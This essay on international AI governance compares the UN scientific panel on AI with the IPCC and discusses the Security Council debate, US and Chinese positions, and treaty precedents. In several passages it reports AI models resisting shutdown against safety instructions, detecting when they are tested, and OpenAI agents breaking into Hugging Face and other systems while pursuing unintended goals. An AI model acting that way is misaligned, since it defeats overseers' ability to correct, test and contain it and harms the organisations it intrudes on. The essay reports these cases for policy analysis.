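
Suppose criminals use Heron to break into a regional hospital through its old appointment software, lock the patient records and demand a ransom.

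An engineer would first ask whether Heron let the criminals do something they couldn't do before. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) contains evidence that it might have. On a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month, but in April 2026 it fixed 423 after using advanced models to find them. Attackers and defenders can both use this skill, so the engineer can't say which side will gain more without knowing how quickly organisations install the fixes.

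An economist would ask why the hospital still had the old software. Replacing it costs the hospital money now, while patients and neighbouring hospitals bear much of the harm from a breach. The UN Panel lists high upfront costs and uncertain returns among the reasons organisations are slow to adopt AI, and these also apply to AI for defence. Requiring every hospital to use the best defences would achieve little in a hospital that cannot pay for them, so the economist might prefer a subsidy or a shared national service.

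A lawyer would want to know who is responsible and which court can decide that. Responsibility could fall on the criminals, Heron's maker, the company that sold the appointment software or the hospital. Much of the evidence would be abroad, in the records of Heron's maker. Even identifying the attacker can be difficult. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police about its July break-in before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

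A social scientist would ask how the criminals got in and whether staff report their mistakes or hide them. Perhaps a receptionist trusted a message that Heron had written in perfect local dialect. The UN Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which an English-language safety test would miss.

These answers affect one another. The economist might favor a heavy fine for the hospital because it gives managers a reason to buy better software. But the fine also gives them a reason to conceal the next breach, and a concealed breach leaves the engineer without data and the lawyer without a case.

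The launch of the UN Panel's report showed why the mix of disciplines matters. Bengio told reporters that economists typically disagree about AI because they differ on how capable it will become. A footnote in the report, about a large survey of economists, AI researchers and others, suggests otherwise. Most of the disagreement was between experts asked to assume the same technical progress, and it concerned how labour markets would absorb AI. If that is right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would leave most of the economic argument unresolved.

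### How the climate panel works

The usual model for an AI assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN organisations founded in 1988. It has 195 member governments. Volunteer scientists review published studies for it, rather than doing new research, and report what is known about climate change, its effects and ways to limit them.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees for expertise and a balance of regions and sexes. The bureau picked 721 authors from 2,858 nominees for the assessment completed in 2023. Other experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Authors must answer every comment, and separate review editors check that they do. The 2021 volume on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments.

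IPCC authors also use fixed terms for uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how much the studies agree. Where they can estimate a probability, "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. Budescu, Broomell and Por found in 2009 that readers interpreted such terms as closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended, a misreading that printing the numbers beside the words helps to reduce.

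Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, with the authors present to reject changes that would make it inaccurate. A government that has approved every sentence can't easily claim later that the findings were fabricated. But delegates can also remove findings that embarrass their governments. In 2014, when approving the summary on reducing emissions, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income level. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments were demanding changes for political reasons.

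The 2021 volume on physical science took this long:

| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and governments agree on an outline | May to September 2017 | 4 months |
| Governments nominate authors and the bureau chooses them | September 2017 to April 2018 | 7 months |
| Authors write a first draft, and experts review it | June 2018 to June 2019 | 12 months |
| Authors revise it, and experts and governments review the second draft | June 2019 to June 2020 | 12 months |
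| Authors finish the report, and governments comment on the summary | June 2020 to June 2021 | 12 months |
| Governments approve the summary | 26 July to 6 August 2021 | 12 days |

The pandemic accounts for a few of these months. An AI report on the same timetable, published this month, would have begun before the release of ChatGPT. Drafting and review took three years, while the notorious final session took less than two weeks. An AI panel could therefore save most of the time by shortening drafting and review, and could still ask governments to approve a summary.

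### The UN Panel and its preliminary report

The UN Panel has no government approval step. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and promise to take no instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Ressa described the group as physicists, doctors, economists and computer scientists, with one philosopher and one journalist. Working groups divide up the subject, and the preliminary report presents findings in seven domains, including technical trends, the economy, human rights and child safety.

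The panel summarises existing research instead of running its own tests. Its members first met in March 2026. They held a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, and according to Ressa they wrote the report in about a month and a half. They were to consult outside experts afterwards.

This haste led to some inconsistencies. The report's executive summary says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives roughly 60 per cent, counts from 1940 and applies the figure only to the United States. The slip is minor, but outside review would probably have caught it. Review does not catch every error, though. In 2007 the climate panel wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and it had to withdraw the claim three years later.

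The report's main findings concern how fast AI is advancing, how well people can control it, and who holds the computing power. One study it cites found that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Tests have not kept up. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and some models can detect when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) will follow instructions. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent.

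The UN Panel also found benefits, but they depend heavily on how people use the technology. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and the screening saved patients' sight because clinics were ready to treat them. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice but worse than expected when tested later. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers reduced the damage. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak, translation software has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A panel of only frontier-model specialists would probably not have reported any of this.

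#### How the report handles disagreement

Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", but the report's own disclaimer describes only a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. The report has no confidence scale like the climate panel's and names no dissenters, so a minister cannot tell a finding that all 40 members accept from one that a dozen of them doubt.

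The report usually presents conflicting studies side by side. For example, one study found that employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. Forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity and growth differ about tenfold. The report also lists seven areas where the evidence doesn't support confident conclusions, including the labour market, the environment and the use of AI to make biological weapons. This list may be the most useful part of the report for a government, because lobbyists who make confident claims in these areas are probably exaggerating.

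The panel's promise not to prescribe policy is harder to keep. Its report says that agentic AI "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a UN platform is a "promising option" for talks between developers and states. These opinions are reasonable, but they are effectively policy recommendations, and the last one favours the UN, which created the panel.

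### Acting before the evidence is clear

The UN Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" that complicates the case for its own work. Governments that regulate AI early have little evidence to go on, but if they wait for more, they may lose the chance to prevent harm. Bengio noted that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two to produce, so they describe models that companies have already replaced. The problem is worse for rare disasters. For example, the clearest evidence that AI can help someone start a pandemic would come only after someone had used it to start one.

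If states must agree on the facts before they agree on rules, any government that wants to avoid rules can keep asking for more research. The international response to ozone loss suggests that full agreement on the facts isn't necessary. Governments knew enough by September 1987 to see that waiting was riskier than acting, and they signed the Montreal Protocol six months before an international scientific review firmly linked man-made chemicals to the loss of ozone.

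Governments also had some warning about uncontrolled AI agents. The preliminary report, published on 1 July, said that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. A government that had waited for proof from outside the laboratory got it within three weeks of the report, too late to prepare.

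Bengio argues that governments should choose policies that work in several possible futures. Some researchers think that progress has reached a plateau, while others expect it to continue or speed up as AI does more of the research. This uncertainty is a good reason to require incident reports and independent tests now, since they would cost little if progress stalled and would be very valuable if it didn't. It is a much weaker reason to freeze development, which would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

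### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report. Countries at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 requested it, and the British government commissioned it and provides its secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the latest edition. An advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and from international organisations, including the EU and the UN, commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided on the text.

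The 2026 edition has a much narrower scope than the UN Panel's report. It covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on new risks from the most capable models. It assesses what these models can do, what dangers they create and how well the available safeguards work. It gives little space to farming, classroom teaching or the benefits of AI in general. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports Bengio's view that agents had risen rapidly since the 2025 edition. He said these agents can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and deal with one another, which leaves people less able to supervise them.

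A regulator deciding how to test a frontier model will get more from the Safety Report, while a government with no such models that is deciding whether to spend money on AI needs the UN Panel. Agreement between the two should not count as independent confirmation, because they share a chair and the UN Panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including for the evidence dilemma.

### Speed and breadth

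A yearly report is too slow for some purposes. The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", published by Anthropic in November 2026, gives a score of 74.2 per cent. Anthropic's model was allowed to use tools, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, anyone relying on the Panel's report five months after its publication would badly underestimate current models. The Panel promises its first comprehensive report in 2027.

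The UN Panel's remedy is the thematic brief, a short report on a single subject that it can issue at any time. The Safety Report's team published two similar updates in autumn 2025. The UN Panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face incident, came out on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. That is far faster than the climate panel usually works, and it was soon enough to inform the leaders who met in New York that week. Two months is too long in an emergency, but regulators and security agencies should handle emergencies anyway. Yearly reports remain adequate for matters that change slowly, such as which languages AI serves badly or which countries own the chips.

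The other worry is that the assessment is too broad. The preliminary report has 58 pages, and the chapter that covers cyberattacks and loss of control also covers electronic waste. Biological weapons get little more than a paragraph, in the discussion of gaps in the evidence. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people will think the report gives too little space to the most severe risks.

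The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose the most severe risk, loss of control, for its first brief. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the argument that loss of control requires a system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that let it do so, and that all three came together in a 2026 incident. The panel does not predict a disaster, but it also does not treat uncertainty as evidence of safety. In a later brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises, the panel tells countries that they can benefit from AI without building frontier models. Many governments would have little interest in a panel that wrote only about loss of control, so briefs on capacity-building probably help to win readers for those on severe risks.

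The exclusion of military AI from the panel's mandate is a bigger problem than the panel's breadth. If a state's armed forces had used Heron to attack the hospital, the panel could not examine the case. Investigators often take months to learn who was behind an attack, so the panel may not even know whether its mandate covers a case.

### Who chooses the experts

The secretary-general proposes the UN Panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. The United States and China, whose companies build almost all the leading models, therefore have four of the 40 seats between them. The limit leaves the panel with less inside knowledge of frontier AI, but it makes the findings harder to dismiss as the view of two powers.

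Jian Wang, one of the Chinese members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, founded Alibaba's cloud business (Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released*, 2026). Someone with his background understands data centres far better than most academics do, but he is now assessing an industry he helped to build. Fudan also notes that the panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for much of the work meant to help poorer ones. Ahmed (2026) makes a more serious accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reporting close links between the panel and donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Full public declarations of members' interests, like those the EU requires of its own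 scientific panel, would let readers judge such links for themselves.

The choice of experts also affects which explanation of an event gets priority. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief on Hugging Face treats the break-in mainly as a failure to align a model, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight that ordinary liability law can address. They also object to the choice of case and to the panel's opacity. Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea of having one.

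Their criticism is partly fair. The panel does say that the immediate lesson concerns neglected cybersecurity, but it calls the models' own goals the graver concern. OpenAI may have secured its test badly, and the models may still have pursued something nobody asked for. A lawyer as lead author would probably have written more about the company's conduct, and so about a remedy governments already have.

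### Does assessment lead to rules?

At the launch in July, a reporter from the news agency AFP pointed out that the climate panel had spent decades explaining the science without solving the problem. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, when the panel published its first assessment. That assessment helped bring about the 1992 climate convention, and nobody knows how high emissions would be without the panel's work, but agreement on the facts has clearly not been enough to solve the problem.

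Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson compared many such exercises in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006). They concluded that to influence people, an assessment must seem to them not only scientifically credible but also relevant to their own decisions and fairly produced. By this standard, the UN Panel should have more influence in Kenya than in the United States, whose government objected to the panel's existence.

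Even readers who are open to scientific evidence change their minds slowly. In an experiment published in 2017, Bosetti and colleagues asked policymakers and negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate conference to estimate global warming by 2100, showed them the forecasts of climate models, and asked again. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs, and less weight than a group of business students did. They revised their estimates more when they saw the individual models' results as well as the overall range. The UN Panel could likewise show how estimates differ instead of printing a single figure.

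What happens after publication matters at least as much. In October 2018 the climate panel reported on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at a UN conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" the report. Britain, by contrast, had an independent committee legally required to advise on climate targets. Within days of the report's publication, the government asked the committee what the findings meant for British law, and by June 2019 Parliament had set a target of net zero emissions by 2050.

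The ozone treaty made this kind of response part of international law. It requires governments to review their limits at least every four years in light of new scientific assessments, and they can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without a new round of ratification. They did so several times as the evidence grew stronger. The AI panels' reports are not tied to any treaty, so the panels have to persuade governments anew with each one.

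## The case against a central body, and whether one could work without the major powers

Governments could agree on the science and still not create an international AI body, because they can refuse to give an outside organisation power over their companies. On 23 September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Panel, and three chief executives asked the UN Security Council for closer cooperation on frontier AI. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, replied that it would not accept global governance.

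### The Security Council meeting

France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. The Council had discussed AI before, but according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France argued that AI belonged before the Council, which deals with threats to peace, because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

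Recent incidents helped France's case. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents during the five-day break-in in July. In May, OpenAI's agents had also played a part in an incident at RubyGems, which distributes software components. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

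Bengio told the ambassadors that agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry, saying they had chosen to race and could choose to slow down. He called for licensing of frontier AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

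Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another about new vulnerabilities.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed a way for states to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's promises. His third proposal was common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security.

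Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about a few companies and countries having much stronger AI than everyone else. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did) and wanted wider use of open-source tools. He also warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery.

Altman and Amodei run companies that could afford to comply with common standards more easily than smaller rivals. But they were contradicting their own government, so commercial interest probably doesn't fully explain their position. Most of what they asked for would not need a central body. Regulators could agree among themselves on what counts as an incident, for example. Verification would be harder without a central body, because neither the United States nor China is likely to trust the other's inspectors.

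The governments were less united than the invited speakers. Barrot wanted states to write common rules within the UN and create a global governance mechanism. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that his country would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. According to 谭, Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI but said that each state should decide how. He wanted any dialogue to be between governments and work by consensus, which would let Russia block anything it opposed.

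### Why the United States and China object

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he said that worries about control do not justify pausing AI or constraining it with a new global structure, and that the United States wants its allies to share in the benefits. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February, he had argued that AI could not lead to a better future under bureaucracies and centralised control.

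His government also doubts the most severe risks. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" at the Security Council's discussion of AI in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. President Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

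The United States also has a commercial reason to oppose a central body. It evidently accepts common standards as long as they are American. CSIS notes that an executive order of July 2025 aims for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered partners "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He meant that a country should try to contribute to the next breakthrough instead of building every layer of its own technology.

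The American position has a stronger defence than Trump's slogan. Voters can remove a government that regulates badly, and national courts can strike down its rules, but an international organisation's mistakes would apply everywhere and be much harder to correct. Many of its members would also be governments that use AI to censor and watch their own citizens. These are good reasons not to give a world body broad power over what AI may say or do, but weak reasons to reject a shared system for reporting incidents. The doubts about loss of control were also easier to defend before OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

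China says it wants global governance, but through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and he opposed exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides. 谭 reported that he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, more say for developing countries, and human control over final military decisions. He also praised open-source AI and China's new organisation in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that at another Council debate, on 24 November, he warned against overstretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers.

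China gives up little by taking this position, since the UN's present AI forums can't inspect a Chinese laboratory. A campaign against technological barriers would also help Chinese companies that American export controls cut off from the best chips. Still, many poorer countries share Fu's complaint about exclusive clubs. If Europe and its partners founded a body, the United States would therefore object to its powers and China would object to its membership.

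### The case for several bodies

Some scholars who want international rules doubt that states should create a powerful new organisation. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, divide the obstacles into two kinds. "First-order" problems arise because there is no world government to enforce promises, so states that distrust one another hold back. AI makes this worse because the same breakthrough can strengthen both an economy and an army. "Second-order" problems come from the institutions themselves, which have gained members since their founding, overlap and adapt slowly.

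Roberts and colleagues cite ordinary failures of international cooperation on AI. All G20 members support "fairness" in AI, but they draw different conclusions from it about facial recognition. By early 2023, fewer than a quarter of the states that had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics were working with UNESCO to apply its tools, and the rest faced no consequences. Roberts and colleagues also expected countries to be slow to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which was then still a draft, and ratification has been slow so far.

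Roberts and colleagues propose strengthening the existing "regime complex", a loose set of institutions that each handle part of a problem, with better links and more staff so that the institutions can support one another. They do not consider the obstacles insurmountable, because a few places have most of the capacity to build and regulate AI. An agreement between China, the EU and the United States might therefore be enough to reduce the main risks. This makes international agreement easier on AI than on health policy in one respect, although those three disagree about what to do.

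Cihon, Maas and Kemp weighed the choice more evenly in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single body has more political weight, and small countries can follow it more easily than a dozen separate forums. But it can be slow, and it can fail if it is badly designed. It also has to choose between strict rules, which keep states away, and weak rules that everyone accepts. With many bodies, governments can choose the most lenient one, but they can also bypass a forum that has stopped working. The three scholars concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

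Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Wyckoff prefer a network to a central body in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings, 2025). Governments, standards organisations and research institutes already cooperate in overlapping groups, which can try different approaches and revise them as AI changes. The international network of AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, supports their argument. Its members have tested models together in several languages, and the United States was a founding member.

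A network is good at developing tests, but it can't make anyone act on the results. If British evaluators discover that Heron helps people make a dangerous virus, they can tell their colleagues in Tokyo and Washington the same afternoon, but Heron will stay online until its maker chooses to withdraw it or a national government orders it to. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how much one trusts that government. The case for a network is therefore strongest for research and standards, and weakest for regulating a company that its own government wants to protect.

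### Three smaller arrangements

#### The US–China channel

Three days after Kratsios spoke in New York, the United States and China announced that Trump and Xi had agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two sides also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to sign a separate memorandum on preventing military crises. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

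As announced, the deal commits the two governments to opening a line and talking. The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details, and Wu mentions no duty to report any particular kind of incident. But the channel could still prevent a disaster. If Heron's agents escaped from an American laboratory and shut down part of a Chinese city's power supply, Beijing might think it was under attack, and a quick explanation then would be more useful than an inspector's report a year later.

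Such a line helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A line between two countries also leaves other countries uninformed, so a bank in Barbados that the same agents had robbed would only learn what happened later.

#### The Paris declaration

The Paris declaration of 9 November has more participants and more ambitious aims. It says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). President Macron held talks with about 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the main AI laboratories. By his account, they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious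 incidents and accountability for developers (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026).

The declaration is a political promise that creates no treaty obligation, so no signatory can take another to court for failing to put a test result in the shared repository. The companies' promises may still have some legal effect. Stanciuc reports that they promised shutdown mechanisms, and a company that falsely tells customers it has a safeguard may break consumer protection law. The repository will be the easiest part to judge. If it contains only tests that models passed, outsiders will learn little from it.

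#### An industry standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own regulator by early 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

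The proposed AI authority is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must generally join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. The AI authority would have no government above it, and nobody has explained how it would punish a member. It also has no founding document yet, so it does not bind anyone.

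American nuclear power offers a more hopeful example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators founded an institute that inspects and rates their plants. They take the institute seriously partly because a bad rating can raise their insurance costs and a government regulator can still close a plant. An AI authority could begin with similar inspections, and a later law could require companies to join. On its own, the authority would probably work best for rules that all its members already want to follow.

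### If the makers of frontier models stay out

Suppose Heron's maker is American, and the EU, Britain, Canada and about 30 other countries set up an AI body without the United States or China. The body asks the maker to test its next model for dangerous abilities and to let inspectors into its laboratory in California. The American government tells the maker to ignore the request. The members then have three main ways to apply pressure.

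#### Trade restrictions

The trade penalties in Trager and colleagues' proposed certification scheme would be hard to use against the United States, because the scheme's members depend on American chips and cloud services. The members have some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, and a European government that depends on American troops for its defence is unlikely to cut off the chip industry's supplies.

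A ban on importing goods made with uncertified AI would be too broad. American companies use AI to design cars, write software and answer customers, so the ban could cover a large part of American exports. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are not a precedent for such a ban, because the United States helped negotiate that treaty and joined it.

#### Market access

A coalition could instead make safety tests a condition of sale. Heron's maker would probably comply, as it would with EU rules, if the tests cost less than it earned in the members' markets. But the coalition could not gain access to the laboratory this way if American law forbade the maker to admit foreign inspectors.

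The EU had a dispute of this kind in 2012, when it began to charge airlines for the carbon emissions of all flights to and from its airports, including the parts flown far outside Europe. China told its airlines not to take part and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012, the month President Obama signed it, the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from other continents.

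The EU did gain something from its charge on airline emissions. In 2016 the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, agreed on a worldwide scheme under which airlines offset part of the growth in their emissions. The scheme is much weaker than the European charge, but governments had discussed the subject for years without agreeing on one. An AI coalition might likewise start by demanding inspections and end with a modest agreement on tests. That would be a reasonable result as long as its members understood that they could not enforce their opening demand.

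#### Control of model access

Members could also order cloud companies, app stores and payment services to block an unlicensed Heron, as Bayer's registry would require. This would be quick, but the members would suffer much of the harm. Their hospitals would lose a tool for finding flaws in their software, while criminals abroad could still use Heron to attack them.

The United States can control access more effectively than the coalition can. Its export controls have already led Anthropic to withdraw models, and it might use such controls again in retaliation. An international body can be vulnerable to American pressure even if the United States is not a member. In 2025 the American government imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, which the United States never joined, and the court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software.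 An AI body that tested models on American cloud services would be at least as vulnerable, so it would need some computing power of its own from the start.

A body without the United States could therefore be useful. It could test the models sold to its members, pool reports of incidents and negotiate common conditions of sale. But, like the EU, it could not regulate a model that an American company used only inside its own laboratory.

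### Landmines and nuclear weapons

A treaty can change the conduct of countries that never join it. Canada, Norway and other governments negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 14 months, outside the usual UN forum, where any state could block progress. More than 120 countries signed the treaty in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

The United States moved closer to following the treaty anyway. It stopped producing these mines. From the 1991 Gulf War until it sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, its own forces used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 President Obama ruled out using them anywhere except the Korean peninsula. China stopped exporting them and destroyed much of its stockpile. The legal trade almost disappeared because most potential buyers had joined the ban.

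The treaty was not the only cause, since the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992. Its influence is also limited. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. President Trump loosened American policy in 2020, and President Biden tightened it in 2022 but later sent mines to Ukraine. Finland, which now leads the push for an AI institution alongside Norway, left the treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia.

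The treaty that bans nuclear weapons has had much less effect on the countries outside it. At the UN, 122 states voted for it in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and the United States, Britain and France said the day it was adopted that they never would. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. Some investment funds have dropped companies that make nuclear weapons, but no government has given up a warhead because of the treaty.

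Two differences probably explain most of this. An army can replace landmines with other weapons, whereas nuclear-armed states think their survival may depend on their warheads. Nearly all of America's NATO allies joined the landmine treaty, which made it awkward for American forces to use mines beside them, but no NATO member has joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty.

Frontier AI as a whole is much more like nuclear weapons in this respect. Neither the United States nor China will give up its best models just because other countries disapprove. But some practices are more like landmines, since a company could give them up without losing much, such as releasing a model without checking whether it helps people make viruses. A body without the major powers would have its best chance with a short list of such practices, especially if America's closest allies adopted it first. Amodei's proposed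 ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would fit on that list, and almost no government would want to oppose it publicly.

### What would change minds

An incident that spread because no outsider had a right to information would be the strongest evidence against opponents of a central body, especially if the home government also learned of it too late, or if the US–China channel existed and nobody used it. If better verification methods let inspectors confirm that a company had followed a rule without seeing its models or code, governments could no longer object that every inspection exposes their secrets.

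The EU's first serious case against an American model maker will help show whether a central body could work. If the company accepts an order to change its model, a larger coalition could expect to achieve more. If the United States responds with tariffs and the EU drops the case, the members of a new body would have to explain why they would resist the same pressure. Supporters of a central body would also have reason to reconsider if smaller arrangements work well. A Paris repository that publishes failed tests, and incident reports that reach other governments within days, would do much of what supporters want from a new institution.

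The United States is very unlikely to join a strong AI body before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but they can't take the country into a treaty by themselves, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate can approve one only with a two-thirds majority.

Congress could still pass a national law on testing and incident reports, if Trump signed it or two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto. An American regulator with the right to enter laboratories would have the access that a foreign coalition lacks. The coalition could then recognise that regulator's work, in an arrangement similar to jurisdictional certification, without the United States having to join. Such a law would also support the opponents' claim that national governments can handle the problem.

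That claim will be harder to believe if Congress passes nothing, because a few American states, foreign markets and the companies themselves will still set most of the rules for the world's leading laboratories. Congress might also let the government forbid American companies to comply with foreign AI rules, repeating what it did for the airlines. A coalition could then cover only the models it can test from outside.

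## What surveys of expert risk estimates have found and how far they can be trusted

Governments disagree about international rules for AI partly because they disagree about how dangerous it is. No AI has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. Researchers instead use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking many specialists to estimate probabilities.

Typical estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity range from well under 1 per cent among skilled forecasters to 5 or 10 per cent among AI researchers. Rewording the question can change the result as much as asking different people.

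### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, has surveyed the same people roughly every month since summer 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel (LEAP) of 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in the AI industry. About 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments on geopolitics, and some 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The project will run for three years, long enough to show whether individuals change their minds.

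Not every LEAP participant answers every survey. *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They also gave the year they expected this if it happened. AGI here means a system on sale that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 80 per cent and 2050 among experts, and 80 per cent and 2047 among superforecasters.

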